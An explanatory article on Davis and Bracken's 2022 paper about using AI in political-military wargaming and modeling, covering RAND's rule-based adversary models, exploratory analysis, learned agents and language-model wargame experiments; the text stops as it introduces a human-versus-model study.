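# Paul K. Davis and Paul Bracken on artificial intelligence for wargaming and modeling

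## What does the article argue, and how has it been received?

*Artificial Intelligence for Wargaming and Modeling* (2022) is an article by Paul K. Davis, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, and Paul Bracken, a professor at Yale University. It is about applying artificial intelligence (AI) to the games and computer models that defense analysts use to study possible wars, particularly wars against nuclear-armed states. RAND, a nonprofit research organization in the United States, has designed such games since the 1950s.

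A wargame is an exercise in which human players make decisions in a simulated conflict or crisis and face the consequences. Officers around a map might decide to reinforce an island, and an umpire might then tell them that their convoy ran into a minefield. A simulation is a computer model that runs forward in time and needs no human players, such as a program that calculates how many aircraft each side has left after each day. Analysts usually call their own side Blue and the adversary Red. An agent is a program that makes a participant's decisions in a game or simulation. A Red agent might decide each simulated morning whether to press an offensive or offer a ceasefire.

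Programmers can build such an agent in two ways. An expert system applies rules that people have written, such as "if Blue has crossed the border and Red's reserves are low, consider a ceasefire". A machine-learning program derives its behavior from data or repeated play. For example, it might fight ten thousand simulated battles and keep the moves that tended to win. An analyst who dislikes what an expert system does can find the rule responsible and argue about it, which is much harder with a learned agent. Expert systems were the main form of AI in 1980s wargaming. Large language models, a form of machine learning, learn from text and can play a role in ordinary language. They came to wargaming only recently.

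### The authors and Proud Prophet

Davis had worked on modeling at RAND for about four decades when the article appeared. In 1984 he and a colleague published a RAND report on models of how conflicts escalate in intensity or scope, up to nuclear use. The report was part of the work on the RAND Strategy Assessment System (RSAS), which Hogan and Brennen (2024), in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, describe as a notable early wargame simulation that could include both human players and expert systems.

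Bracken, by contrast, trained in engineering and operations research and wrote on nuclear command, meaning how leaders and their staffs control nuclear forces and how that control can fail. In 1983 he served as a chronicler of Proud Prophet, a secret American wargame that simulated a war with the Soviet Union.

Proud Prophet involved more than 200 people. The economist Thomas Schelling helped design it, and the organizers built it around real war plans. Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff took part, though most other players did not know this. In the game, Soviet forces broke into northern Germany, and Weinberger authorized eleven small nuclear artillery rounds to stabilize the front. The Soviet advance paused, but the Soviet side then replied with nuclear artillery of its own. Over the following simulated days, both sides struck deeper and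 with larger weapons. Each could use a simulated hotline to explain that it meant its strikes to be limited, but neither trusted the other's messages. By the end, the exchanges had destroyed London, Paris and every major city in Germany and Poland, and killed about half a billion people. Afterwards, the idea that a government could manage nuclear escalation step by step lost favor among American policymakers.

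The Red players worked from a written strategic plan that listed Soviet goals, beginning with the survival of Communist Party rule, and fourteen principles of strategy, such as avoiding two-front wars and using truces to regroup. Such a plan is an adversary model, meaning an explicit account, in prose or code, of how an opponent perceives a situation and chooses among options. Americans wrote this one and played it through only once, so the result is weak evidence of what Soviet leaders would have done. It is better evidence about the players, who could not convince each other of their intentions even though they had a direct line and strong reasons to stop.

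### Publication

The *Journal of Defense Modeling and Simulation* published the article online in February 2022 and in print almost three years later, in volume 22, issue 1, pages 25 to 40 (Davis and Bracken, 2025). The article therefore predates OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022, although its 2025 print date may lead readers to take it for a response to the wave of interest in language models that followed. The abstract in the print record is identical to the one RAND posted in February 2022.

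The print issue is largely about AI and wargaming. RePEc, an online index of research papers, lists its contents as an editorial, *Artificial intelligence and wargaming* (Wong, Ryseff and Riggs, 2025), and five papers. Davis and Bracken treat AI as a tool for the people who design and play the game, whereas in at least two of the other papers it is part of the war that the players imagine. In *Gaming AI without AI*, Frank (2025) asks how players can explore the effects of AI on warfare when the real systems do not yet exist. In *An experiment in tactical wargaming with platforms enabled by artificial intelligence*, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2025) changed the rules of a commercial tabletop game to allow for autonomous combat vehicles.

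### The argument

The account of the argument given here rests on the article's published abstract, its keywords and the works that cite it.

Davis and Bracken begin the abstract by defining their subject as "political-military" modeling and gaming of conflicts with nations that have weapons of mass destruction and other advanced capabilities in space, in cyberspace and in long-range precision weapons. A model of a tank battle can be scored by vehicles lost and ground held, but a model of a crisis between nuclear powers also has to represent how leaders decide whether to fight, what to threaten and when to stop, because much of the outcome depends on their thinking.

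Hence the main recommendation, which is that AI should help players and agents to understand the "possible perspectives, perceptions, and calculations" of adversaries who act under uncertainty and with mistaken impressions. Suppose that Blue moves its bombers to remote airfields to protect them from attack. Red's satellites show bombers leaving their usual bases, and Red's staff must decide whether Blue is taking cover or getting ready to strike. If Red also believes, wrongly, that Blue's president is looking for a war to win an election, the second reading will seem the likelier one. A useful aid for the Blue player would lay out both readings, and what Red might do under each, before the order goes out. (The example is an illustration and does not come from the article.)

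The recommendation consistently uses "possible" with plurals, since the aim is to produce a range of ways the adversary may see things, not necessarily to identify the true one. It is meant to help simulated agents as well as people. A Red agent in a simulation needs a picture of Blue, and that picture should be able to be wrong, because real adversaries misjudge each other. This goal differs from building the strongest possible player, since an agent that always finds Red's best move would poorly represent a frightened government with bad intelligence.

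Davis and Bracken also argue in their abstract that the AI's content should account for both the risk of escalation to a catastrophe that nobody wins and the possibility of outcomes with "meaningful winners and losers". Most people would accept each point on its own, but building both into one game is hard because they place conflicting demands on the designer.

If every path to nuclear use ends in ruin for both sides, players learn caution, which is a reasonable lesson to take from Proud Prophet. They may also conclude that Red would never dare to use nuclear weapons because it knows this too. Players then cannot face an adversary who thinks it can win a short war, or practice ending a war on tolerable terms after the first nuclear weapon has been used. If the designer does allow for victory, players will look for a way to win. AI agents will search more thoroughly and will find any gap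 in the escalation rules that makes the consequences of nuclear use seem minor.

A little arithmetic, again not from the article, shows how much can hang on a guess. Let a successful limited strike be worth 10 points to Red, a general nuclear war minus 1,000, and doing nothing zero. If *p* is the chance that the strike leads to general war, then the expected score of striking is

10(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p*,

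which is positive only when *p* is below about 1 percent. A Red agent that puts the chance at half a percent expects to gain about 5 points and strikes. One that puts it at 2 percent expects to lose about 10 and holds back. Nobody has data that could settle which figure is right. Nor does it help much to make the penalty for general war larger, since that only moves the threshold lower and, far enough along, produces a Red that never strikes at all. What matters for the game, moreover, is the figure that Red believes, and Blue may have a poor idea of what that is.

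The keywords, drawn from decision research and defense modeling, suggest how Davis and Bracken would approach such a problem. They include "decision-making under deep uncertainty", the study of choices where experts cannot agree on the right model or probabilities, and "massive scenario generation", the use of computers to produce very large numbers of variations on a scenario. Another is "exploratory analysis and modeling". Exploratory analysis means running a model across many combinations of uncertain assumptions instead of making one best-estimate forecast. Applied to the sum above, it would map the conditions under which Red strikes rather than give a single answer on whether it does. The keywords also include "cognitive modeling", the representation of how people perceive and reason. They include "artificial intelligence" but not machine learning, and the abstract refers only to "several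 types of AI functionality".

Davis and Bracken also draw implications for families of models, simulations and games, meaning sets of related tools that differ in detail and purpose. A simple model is quick enough to run thousands of times, a detailed simulation can be used to check whether the forces could do what the simple model assumes, and a game with human players brings out moves and misunderstandings that neither program contained. The case for such a family follows fairly directly from the earlier claims, since no single tool can both search a wide range of assumptions and show how people behave when they are afraid or confused.

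The last item is decision aids, tools that help a person assess a situation or compare options. The abstract covers aids "with and without AI", informed by theory and by exploratory work that uses simulation, history and earlier wargames. An aid without AI could be a sheet of paper listing three explanations of Red's last move and the evidence that would distinguish them. If a sheet like that is enough, a team has little reason to build software. Because the article includes such aids, it is not simply a case for more AI. The aids are also meant for wargaming, and a government's use of them in a real crisis would be a further step with higher stakes.

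Davis and Bracken's argument applies to a very wide range of exercises. Hogan and Brennen quote the article as using "wargame" for "everything from small seminar exercises" to "large multi-day, multi-team wargames", and they follow it in not requiring more than one opposing side. A single team that talks its way through a crisis set by a moderator therefore counts. Black and Darken (2024) collect several other definitions in *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making*. The American military's manual on joint planning requires people who make decisions and respond to the consequences. An older Navy text by Francis McHugh describes a simulation that follows predetermined rules, without mentioning players, while Peter Perla, who wrote a standard book on the subject, includes players on opposing sides. Davis and Bracken's broad usage makes aids harder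 to evaluate, because one that works in a two-hour seminar may be useless in a week-long game with several teams. A trial in one format would therefore be weak evidence for the other.

The article is, overall, a proposal about design. Its abstract uses the verbs "could", "should" and "discuss", and reports no experiment showing that players with AI support understood an adversary better than players without it. Support for the proposal has to come from elsewhere, partly from Davis's earlier systems and partly from later work by others.

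### Reception

Later authors have cited the article more often than they have discussed it. Hogan and Brennen make the fullest use of it. They built Snow Globe, a system in which language models can play and referee open-ended games, and they draw on the article for the definition of a wargame, the history of RSAS and its expert-system players, and the general point that people have long seen value in automating play. The definition shapes what their system has to handle, but they do not discuss the argument about misperception or the two kinds of outcome. When they compare their method with the RAND work at the end of their paper, they use the 1984 report on escalation instead.

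The *RUSI Journal*, published by a London defense institute, ran two relevant articles in its last issue of 2023. In *Generative AI and Wargaming*, Hinton, a British army officer, considers how generative AI can support military wargaming. Hinton cites Davis and Bracken twice, both times with "Technology" in place of "Modeling" in the title. One citation is general and appears alongside a report on AI in wargaming from the Alan Turing Institute. The other is to a single page, the thirteenth of sixteen, so Hinton had a particular point in mind, unlike most authors who cite the article. It comes between a reference on trust in AI within defense organizations and one on human-machine teaming.

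Barzashka (2023), in *Seeking Strategic Advantage*, asks whether AI might replace human-driven wargames and whether a selective combination of people and machines could offer the best of both. Davis and Bracken's article is on a closely related subject, but Barzashka cites it only once, in a note that also cites a 1980 overview of RAND's Strategic Assessment Center. The pairing suggests that Barzashka cites the article mainly to show how long RAND has worked in this area.

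*Scaling Intelligent Agents in Combat Simulations for Wargaming* (Black and Darken, 2024) cites the article only in passing. Black and Darken, of the Naval Postgraduate School in California, cite Davis and Bracken for the statement that wargaming is under pressure to use modern technology "such as AI". Their companion paper of the same year, the one with the collected definitions, has 84 references but does not cite the article. The two pairs of researchers also have different aims, though neither paper mentions this. Black and Darken want to train an agent of superhuman skill that can advise commanders, while Davis and Bracken want help in understanding an opponent who may be confused, which skill at winning does not provide by itself.

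The most extensive later survey, *Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025), reviews 100 unclassified studies of AI in wargames. Matlin and colleagues say that language models are fast approaching expert human ability in strategic planning and will one day surpass it. They call for more research on whether people can understand and safely rely on AI in open-ended games. They cite a 2017 paper by Davis on combining models with human wargames, but not the 2022 article.

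No sustained critique of the article appears to exist. None of these authors disputes its argument or has tested its proposals. This may be partly because language models became the main topic in discussions of AI and wargaming within a year of the article's appearance online. Authors who wanted to know what a chatbot could do in a game had little reason to argue with a paper written before chatbots were available to try.

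## How can a program represent an adversary's reasoning?

Davis spent much of the 1980s on programs that did roughly what he and Bracken call for in the 2022 abstract. The programs represented an opponent as a set of aims, habits and beliefs, including mistaken ones, and worked out what such an opponent would do next. Bracken knew the work by 1986, when Davis, Bankes and Kahan thanked him for reviewing *A New Methodology for Modeling National Command Level Decisionmaking in War Games*.

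### The RAND Strategy Assessment System

RSAS could replace every team in a traditional political-military wargame with a program. A Red Agent made decisions for the Soviet Union and the Warsaw Pact, a Blue Agent for the United States and NATO, and a Green Agent for countries other than the superpowers. A Force Agent moved the armies, calculated losses and tracked time. People could take over these roles, and in most research they filled at least one. One reason Davis and colleagues automated Red in particular was that wargames were chronically short of specialists who could play the Soviet leadership. An automated Red would also behave the same way each time, so organizers could give several Blue teams the same problem.

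The Force Agent was a conventional numerical simulation. The Red and Blue agents followed if-then rules written in Rand-Abel, a language that RAND designed so that analysts with little programming experience could read and change the rules. Each of these two agents had a model of the national leadership and, below it, models of military commanders. The leadership model picked a war plan, the commander models turned it into orders, and the Force Agent simulated the resulting battles. The leadership model then stayed inactive until something happened that the plan did not allow for, such as an escalation by the other side.

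The program picked Red's plan from a library that people had written beforehand. This was a serious restriction, since Red could surprise Blue only with a plan that some analyst had already thought of. Davis and colleagues accepted it because they thought inventing a sensible strategy from nothing was far beyond the AI of the time.

### From an essay to a set of rules

The 1986 method starts with a picture of a leadership, which Davis and colleagues call an "image", and moves to code later. They call the imagined Soviet leaderships Ivans and the American ones Sams. The analyst first limits the range of scenarios, then writes a short essay on how the leadership behaves and why. The prototypes mostly covered wars that begin with a Soviet invasion of Iran and may spread to Europe.

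Their main example is Ivan K. He is somewhat aggressive and contemptuous of the United States, but he also thinks Americans might become irrational if provoked into war. He takes opportunities to expand, one step at a time. He does not want a war in Europe and strongly dislikes the idea of nuclear war, though he would not shrink from one he believed inevitable.

The analyst next fills in a checklist of twenty attributes, such as whether the leadership is risk-taking, pragmatic or risk-averse. Half of them describe what the leadership believes about others, including how willing the opponent is to use nuclear weapons and whether allies will take part. These beliefs can be wrong, so a Sam might mistake a cautious Ivan for a risk-taker. The analyst then sketches decision trees for a few important moments, uses a grid of seventeen levels of conflict to mark which moves up or down the leadership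 would consider, and writes out some guiding principles. One of Ivan K's principles is that he can always end a war if he has met his firm objectives and Blue will no longer pose a serious threat.

The steps are meant to be quick, and their main use is to expose gaps and contradictions before anyone writes a rule. Davis and colleagues note that their own essay on Ivan K leaves out his attitude to war at sea. The method cannot show that the image of the adversary is accurate. One reviewer called Ivan K "mealy-mouthed" and unlike any Soviet leader the West would meet in a crisis, while others found him very realistic.

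### One decision, step by step

Suppose Soviet forces are advancing in Western Europe and someone has fired a few nuclear weapons as a demonstration. Red, the Soviet side, can stop, continue at this level, or escalate to general use of tactical nuclear weapons. Davis and colleagues print sample rules from several stages of such a war, and together these show how the program chooses among these options.

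The leadership model first assesses the situation by reducing the war to a few broad judgments: how things stand, what the prospects are, how large the risks are and whether there is warning of an enemy escalation. Each judgment depends on more detailed variables, down to the position of the front line and counts of weapons. The judgments also reflect the leader's values. Under one rule, written for a war that has already reached general tactical nuclear use, Ivan K regards his goals in the main theater as met only if his army has reached its objectives and he has at least a two-to-one advantage in nuclear forces in Europe. If that ratio drops to 0.65, he counts the situation as one of serious losses, regardless of how far his army has advanced.

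The program revises its picture of the opponent as events unfold. Ivan K chooses among six possible Blues. Blue 1 might surrender rather than risk a large war, Blue 3 follows NATO's declared policy to the limit, and Blue 6 will fight a nuclear war to avoid losing. In the sample logic, Ivan K first expects Blue 1. During a conventional war in Europe, a warning that Blue may use nuclear weapons there moves him to Blue 3, and a warning of wider use moves him directly to Blue 6. If more than ten days of fighting pass without any warning, he returns to Blue 1. He would therefore mistake a real Blue that was merely slow to decide for a timid one, and plan accordingly. According to the 2022 abstract, players and agents should understand this kind of mistaken impression.

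The program can now use a decision table to choose what Red does. In the sample table for this stage of the war, Red ends the war if it has met its goals in the main theater, whatever is happening elsewhere. If Red is making progress, with good prospects and low risks, it prefers to keep fighting at the present level, and its second choice is general use of tactical nuclear weapons.

Before acting, the Red program tests its preferred plan in what Davis and colleagues call a look-ahead. It copies the state of the war and runs the whole simulation forward, using Red's picture of Blue in place of the real one. If the plan fails in the look-ahead, Red tries other strategies and objectives, and then its second choice of escalation level. A Red model that prefers not to escalate can therefore escalate anyway because its picture of Blue is wrong, without any rule that describes it as wanting a nuclear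 war. In principle, the imagined Blue could run its own look-ahead with an imagined Red, and so on without end. Davis and colleagues prevented this by giving the imagined opponent only simple rules.

Finally, the program settles details such as which commanders may fire nuclear weapons, and it logs the reasons for its decisions so that an analyst can find the rule to change. The sample table is for an unnamed Ivan. Under Ivan K's principles, demonstrative nuclear use is a foolish or unstable level of war that he may escalate out of, so his table might well reverse the two choices. Two specialists who disagreed about Soviet leaders could trace their disagreement to the order of two lines in the table.

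The models represented a leadership as a single mind without factions and left out the short-term political pressures that often dominate real crises. By April 1986, nobody had used them in an applied study.

### Where the rules came from

Some of the content for the rules came from *Concepts and Models of Escalation* (Davis and Stan, 1984), which reviewed Soviet and Western writing on escalation and built a framework for turning it into rules. Davis and Stan counted both the spread of a war to new regions and the move to more destructive weapons as escalation. They also separated decisions meant to send a signal from decisions meant to win battles, a distinction that matters because they expected the two sides to differ on it. NATO leaned towards small steps that might restore deterrence. If Soviet leaders felt unacceptably threatened and saw no political way out, their forces would probably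 fight as they had trained, decisively and to destroy the opponent. A NATO strike meant as a signal might therefore draw a reply designed to win the war.

Davis and Stan thought that a program that simply followed Soviet doctrine would be a poor basis for analysis, and so would rules that assumed the other side reasons as Westerners do. They expected Soviet leaders to follow doctrine in a clear-cut war for survival, but to behave in more complicated ways in the murkier conflicts that were more likely. They did not expect the finished rules to be an "answer machine".

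An alternative to such rules was formal decision analysis, in which the analyst assigns probabilities and values to outcomes and computes the best option. Glaser and Davis (1983), in *Treatment of Escalation in the Rand Strategy Assessment Center*, concluded that these calculations could be invaluable for developing and checking rules, even if few of the calculations remained in the final programs.

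An expert system usually copies the judgment of people with a track record, such as doctors, who see many patients and learn which diagnoses were right. Nobody has that kind of experience of war between superpowers, so Davis (1988), in *Applying Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Strategic-Level Gaming and Simulation*, discusses how to represent knowledge in a field with no acknowledged experts and no experimental data. In the 1986 report, Davis and colleagues had already concluded that they should build several Ivans and Sams and give up on validation in the ordinary sense. They asked instead whether a model usually did as well as the human control team in a wargame, whether it considered the variables that experienced policymakers think important, and whether working with it helped analysts find out where they disagreed.

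These are reasonable tests for an aid to thinking, but a model could pass them all and still be wrong about what Moscow would do. Davis and colleagues believed their prototypes already met some of the tests, and they called their conclusions "unabashedly subjective".

### Saddam Hussein on a few slides

RSAS grew to about a million lines of code. In a 2002 paper, which Kulick and Davis reprinted in *Modeling Adversaries and Related Cognitive Biases* (2003), Davis called it an intellectual and technical success that hardly anyone used in full. Most users found it overwhelming. They ran the combat model and usually preferred human teams to the agents. After the Cold War ended, support for the effort fell away and the agents went out of use. Davis concluded that agents on this scale had cost far too much for the insight they gave, and that their complexity got in the way of clear thinking.

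Davis and John Arquilla, a RAND colleague, began modeling Saddam Hussein in 1990 using only presentation slides. Davis later called the approach synthetic cognitive modeling. Such a model represents the summary a leader might give his advisers after deliberating, explaining which options fail, why, and which one he will take. It is not meant to imitate the untidy process by which he takes in information. It assumes only "limited rationality". The leader considers the likely, best and worst outcomes of a fair range of options, but he may be badly misinformed and may make a terrible choice.

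In one of the Saddam models, he has grandiose regional ambitions, is short of money, is convinced that the United States and the Gulf states are conspiring against him, and is contemptuous of American staying power. To judge how risky an invasion of Kuwait would look to him, Davis and Arquilla drew a diagram of the factors he would weigh. One was American resolve, which depended on the resolve of President George H. W. Bush, Congress and the allies. They then made a table with a row for each combination of judgments. The grid below condenses the plausible rows for a Saddam who thinks the Americans are unlikely to defend Kuwait itself, and shows how risky he would consider an invasion.

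| Chance that the U.S. deploys into Saudi Arabia | Risk if that would be very bad for him | Risk if it would be bad | Risk if it would be marginal |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Very high | High | Marginal |
| Marginal | High | Marginal | Low |
| Low | Low | Low | Very low |

Even if Saddam accepts that an American deployment would be very bad for him, his estimate of the risk ranges from very high to low, depending on whether he expects one. If he doubted Bush's resolve, he could invade without being reckless by his own standards.

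The table covers only risk. How much risk a leader will accept depends on how he feels about his present position. To represent this, the models draw on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people choose under risk. Davis and Arquilla (1991), in *Thinking About Opponent Behavior in Crisis and Conflict*, assume that opponents become unreasonably willing to take risks as they grow more dissatisfied with their situation. Simple arithmetic explains part of this effect. In the earlier calculation about a limited nuclear strike, doing nothing scored zero, and Red struck only if it put the chance of general war below about 1 percent. If Red's leaders expect doing nothing to score minus 100, the threshold rises to about 11 percent. Davis and Arquilla assume that a desperate leader will accept even more risk than this calculation justifies.

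Davis attributes American officials' misjudgment of Saddam in 1990 to mirror-imaging, the assumption that an opponent thinks as we do. They credited him with their own caution and preference for small steps. The models counter this by starting from the leader's grievances, speeches and opinion of the United States. In *Simple Culture-Informed Models of the Adversary*, Davis (2016) adds history, culture, personality and imperfect information to what a modeler has to consider. This is more advice than procedure, and a modeler who misreads the culture will build that mistake into the model.

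Davis reports mixed results. In July 1990 he and his colleagues ran a game for American officials about an Iraqi threat to Kuwait. The players spent two hours repeating that Saddam was bluffing before they worked through what to do if he was not. He invaded a few weeks later, and Davis says that one player, a senior intelligence officer, was perhaps the first official to foresee the invasion. In the mid-1990s Davis and a colleague quickly applied the same method to North Korea under its new ruler, Kim Jong Il. Officials found the analysis interesting but unpersuasive. In 2002 Davis doubted that it was worth agonizing over how Osama bin Laden thought, and proposed separate models of al Qaeda's top leaders, lieutenants, foot soldiers, financiers and other parts of its network.

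All of these accounts come from Davis, who built the models, and one successful warning does not establish a track record. Davis is fairly careful in his claims, describing the work as a mixture of art and science that has produced useful insights. Asked in effect whether his method gives better results than its competitors, he wrote in 2002, "I don't know," though he did claim that decision-makers would find its reasoning easy to follow.

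### A persona in a sentence

A language model can play a leader without rules or tables. Snow Globe, Hogan and Brennen's system, sends a language model the history of the game, a written persona and a question about what the player does next. Another call to a language model acts as moderator and describes what happens when the players' plans interact.

Hogan and Brennen tested whether the persona makes a difference. They invented two Central Asian countries, Azuristan and Crimsonia, that both want a disputed province, and gave each leader either a "dove" or a "hawk" persona. The dove's goal is to avoid war at all costs, while the hawk puts national aims first, "even if it requires starting a war". Each pairing played 20 games, and each game was a single move covering one year. Armed conflict broke out in 1 of the 20 games between two doves, 4 of the 20 between a dove in Azuristan and a hawk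 in Crimsonia, and 14 of the 20 between two hawks.

Hogan and Brennen warn against relying heavily on the raw frequencies, and the sample is small. If the personas made no difference, a gap as wide as the one between 1 and 4 would still appear about a third of the time. The jump from 4 to 14 is much harder to attribute to chance, and it shows that personas can steer these games, which an earlier study with a menu of fixed choices had not found. But the hawk's persona nearly specifies the result, so the test is mainly evidence that the model followed its instructions. The moderator writes the outcome, so it is also unclear how many of the wars the leaders chose and how many the moderator added.

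Snow Globe saves a great deal of time. Davis and Stan expected that writing their rules systematically would take many months, while Snow Globe needs a sentence or two for each leader. Hogan and Brennen ran another of their exercises in under a minute, compared with twenty minutes or more for a group of people. A Snow Globe player can also propose anything that can be put into words, whereas Red in RSAS was limited to its library of plans.

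For Davis and colleagues, though, the prose description was an early step, and much of the value came from the work that followed. An analyst writing Ivan K's rules for a naval war would discover that the essay did not cover the subject, and would have to decide what Ivan K thought. A language model given the same essay would produce a fluent answer, and the analyst might never notice that the model had made up Ivan K's view. Hogan and Brennen regard such invention as essential to open-ended play, and they are right that the game would stall without it, but it is a weakness when the purpose is to find out which assumptions about an opponent lead to war.

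A language model can give reasons for a move, but those reasons are more generated text and may not match whatever produced the move. Rules can also be hard to understand, and the rule-based RSAS overwhelmed some of its users. A short table is easier to check. For example, Davis's full table for Saddam includes a column for Arab attitudes to the invasion, but this column never changes the result. Wherever two rows differ only in that column, the risk is the same. Davis may have intended this or overlooked it, but a reader can find it by hand in a few minutes and ask him about it.

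## Where can machine learning help, and why keep human players?

An analyst who has written down an adversary's reasoning, in a table or a persona, cannot easily see what the account leaves out. Davis proposes having people play through the same problem and watching for anything they do that the model does not allow for.

### The model-game-model cycle

Davis calls this procedure model-game-model. Analysts build a simple model, run a human wargame designed around it, and revise the model based on what the players did. *Illustrating a Model-Game-Model Paradigm for Using Human Wargames in Analysis* (Davis, 2017) describes one cycle on crisis planning for the Korean peninsula. The first model came from theory. The team then ran a game in Seoul to explore which options people would consider, how they would judge them and what they would be unsure about. Much of the model held up, but the game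 revealed missing options and considerations, which the team added.

Davis recommends the cycle when analysts already know a good deal and have a model worth criticizing. He thinks other approaches work better when no good model exists, when analysts mainly need fresh ideas, or when stakeholders have to help build the model from the start.

Bartels (2017), in *Adding Shots on Target*, gives a more concrete example of what a game can reveal. A RAND team had sketched a model of how a conflict in space might escalate. Before paying for a program that could examine thousands of cases, the team asked experts to play a short manual game. The players repeatedly escalated because they felt they had to "appear strong", as the model predicted. They also took actions purely to signal their intentions, a kind of action the model did not include. Without the game, the program could have examined thousands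 of cases without any signaling in them.

A player's move that the model did not predict is better evidence than one it did. Experts may behave as the model predicts because they learned the subject from the same books as the people who built it. But Bartels notes that players are often not the real decision-makers, and she suggests checking a surprising move against the adversary's doctrine or past behavior.

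### Exploring many cases

Once the model includes what the players brought up, analysts can run it under many different assumptions. This is the "exploratory analysis" listed in the 2022 keywords. A model with ten uncertain factors, such as warning time, allied support and Red's opinion of Blue's resolve, has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations if each factor has three levels. A program that needs one second per run would finish them in under seventeen hours. Each human game follows a single path, so if a game takes a day, playing every combination would take more than 160 years.

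Ordinary sensitivity analysis needs far fewer runs, only 21 in this example, because it starts from a best estimate and changes one factor at a time. But it misses the effects of combinations. Blue might cope with either a short warning or an ally that refuses to lend its airfields, yet lose the war if both happen. Davis (2005), in *Introduction to Multiresolution, Multiperspective Modeling (MRMPM) and Exploratory Analysis*, therefore insists on varying the factors together. He illustrates this with an invasion in which Red has 3, 6 or 12 divisions, the allies have 0, 3 or 6 brigades, and American deployment begins anywhere from ten days before the attack to five days after it. With a few more such choices, one familiar scenario becomes about 2,500 cases.

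Davis calculates that testing every combination of eight factors with five values each takes about 390,000 runs, and even if a computer can manage them, somebody has to understand the results. He prefers simple models with roughly 3 to 12 uncertain inputs. An analyst can handle more inputs by assigning probabilities and sampling, but outcomes are then harder to trace to their causes, and the average may blend strategically different situations. In *Exploratory Analysis*, Davis also points to statistical designs that select a small, informative set of runs. The aim is to find the conditions under which a war goes badly and hedge against them, for example by storing equipment in the region beforehand. In *An Analysis-Centric View of Wargaming, Modeling, Simulation, and Analysis* (2022), Davis varies assumptions about Red's thinking in the same way.

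Massive scenario generation goes further, because it does not need to start from a good model. In RAND's *Enhancing Strategic Planning with Massive Scenario Generation* (2007), Davis and two colleagues tried it once with a reasonable but untested model and once with only a list of conditions that might distinguish one situation from another, drawn from one analyst's thinking and a group brainstorm. The computer then produced scenarios in bulk, and the researchers tried several methods to interpret them, including filters drawn from machine learning. A learning program can do a modest but useful job here by searching thousands of bad outcomes for what they have in common. Davis and his colleagues called their results preliminary. They expected the technique to widen planners' sense of what could happen and to identify questions worth testing in games, but they did not show that planners who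 used it made better decisions.

Davis has not proposed any of this to replace human play. In the 2005 tutorial, he writes that families of models "aren't good enough" without human games, which draw on the knowledge of military officers and unconventional thinkers. In *Capabilities for Joint Analysis in the Department of Defense*, he urges the Pentagon to make more use of simple models and human wargaming.

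### What learned agents can do

Machine learning agents can also play the game. Black and Darken train agents by reinforcement learning, in which an agent plays repeatedly and learns from rewards and penalties. The method has produced superhuman players of games such as Go, but a large wargame may contain hundreds of units, and the number of possible situations grows too fast for an agent to learn them all.

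Black and Darken propose dividing the work among programs as an army does among ranks, an approach called hierarchical reinforcement learning. A "commander" program uses a coarse map to set a general posture, such as attack or defense. A "manager" turns this into objectives for groups of units, and an "operator" moves a single unit using a detailed view of its surroundings. Each program has a smaller problem to learn. When they published in 2024, Black and Darken had designed the hierarchy but not yet trained it as a whole.

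Their most striking result came from a component that selects among several behavior models, each a complete way of playing that was either scripted by a person or learned. For each model, Black and Darken trained a separate neural network to predict the final score if Blue played that way from the present position onward. Whenever a unit is due to act, the selector compares the predictions and lets the most promising model choose that one action. This arrangement scored 62.6 percent better than the best single model. Adding more models improved the score further even when the new ones were poor overall, presumably because a model that usually plays badly may still be the best available at, say, holding a town.

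The comparison is with Black and Darken's other agents, not with people. The game also took place in Atlatl, a combat simulation its developers kept simple so that they could run experiments quickly. Its rules involve no chance, and the score depends on kills, losses and control of urban areas. In another experiment, two learned agents beat a scripted one by about a third on average over 1,000 games, but they had trained on a single starting position. Black and Darken were still testing whether such agents could handle random starting positions.

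Each score prediction also assumes that Red will keep to one particular behavior model, so the selector depends on an adversary model, much as Ivan K's look-ahead did. If the real Red plays differently, the predicted scores may be wrong and the selector may choose badly.

That problem is manageable in Atlatl, where researchers can add another Red and play more games, but it is much harder in a political crisis. The two agents in the smaller experiment needed 2 million training steps, which was feasible because the simulation could return a correct score every time. Nobody has a simulation that correctly predicts how the Chinese or Russian leadership would respond to a blockade, and history offers few comparable crises to learn from. Researchers could let an agent practice against a simulated leadership, but somebody would have to write or train that leadership first, and the agent would learn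 to exploit the designer's opinions about how the leadership behaves.

Scoring is also a problem. Units lost are easy to count, but players may reasonably disagree about how much territory a government should give up to keep an alliance together. Black and Darken do not expect AI to replace human judgment in the foreseeable future. Good tactical advice from their agents would still be useful in a political game. For instance, players could learn from it that the landing they are threatening would probably fail.

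### What people add

RAND's prototype of RSAS in the early 1980s included automated players. Bennett and Davis (1984), in *The Role of Automated War Gaming in Strategic Analysis*, report that experience with the prototype had raised "very challenging issues" about how to use people and machines together effectively.

The answer depends partly on what the game is for. Hogan and Brennen say that the chief benefit of human play is what the players learn, while automation makes it possible to repeat a game many times and see the range of outcomes. Reading a summary of automated games doesn't give an officer practice in making decisions.

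Emery (2021) makes a stronger claim in *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*, that taking part in a game can change the decisions people make. In the mid-1950s, two divisions of RAND each built a "Cold War Game". The mathematicians' version was a highly abstract model of international politics, and its players used nuclear weapons several times. In one game, the United States and the Soviet Union began by using hydrogen bombs, and then a third player, a fictional Middle East, occupied both countries. The social scientists' version was far more realistic, and its players never used nuclear weapons. One participant, W. P. Davison, recalled a "sense of crushing responsibility". People who had called for bold policies in print or in the classroom became as cautious in the game as the leaders they had criticized. Emery argues that realism engaged the players' emotions and, through them, their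 moral judgment.

People played both games, so the contrast is evidence about realism, not automation. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, whose experiment comes next, cite Emery's article for the claim that replacing human players with computer models led to more nuclear use, but these two games cannot support that. The games also differed in their players as well as their designs, since one group were mathematicians and the other social scientists. Proud Prophet fits Emery's argument poorly because it was highly realistic and still ended in catastrophe, so realism may make people more careful but does not guarantee restraint.

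In Emery's account, the social scientists complained that the mathematicians' game still depended on judgment, which was hidden in how they defined the variables. Judgment is hidden in the same way in the reward used to train an agent by reinforcement learning, because somebody decided how much a captured town is worth.

### Experts and language models in the same game

Language models partly avoid the shortage of data because they learn from text, including a great deal about crises. Researchers can test whether the models decide as people do. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave the same wargame to 214 national security experts in 48 teams and to three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

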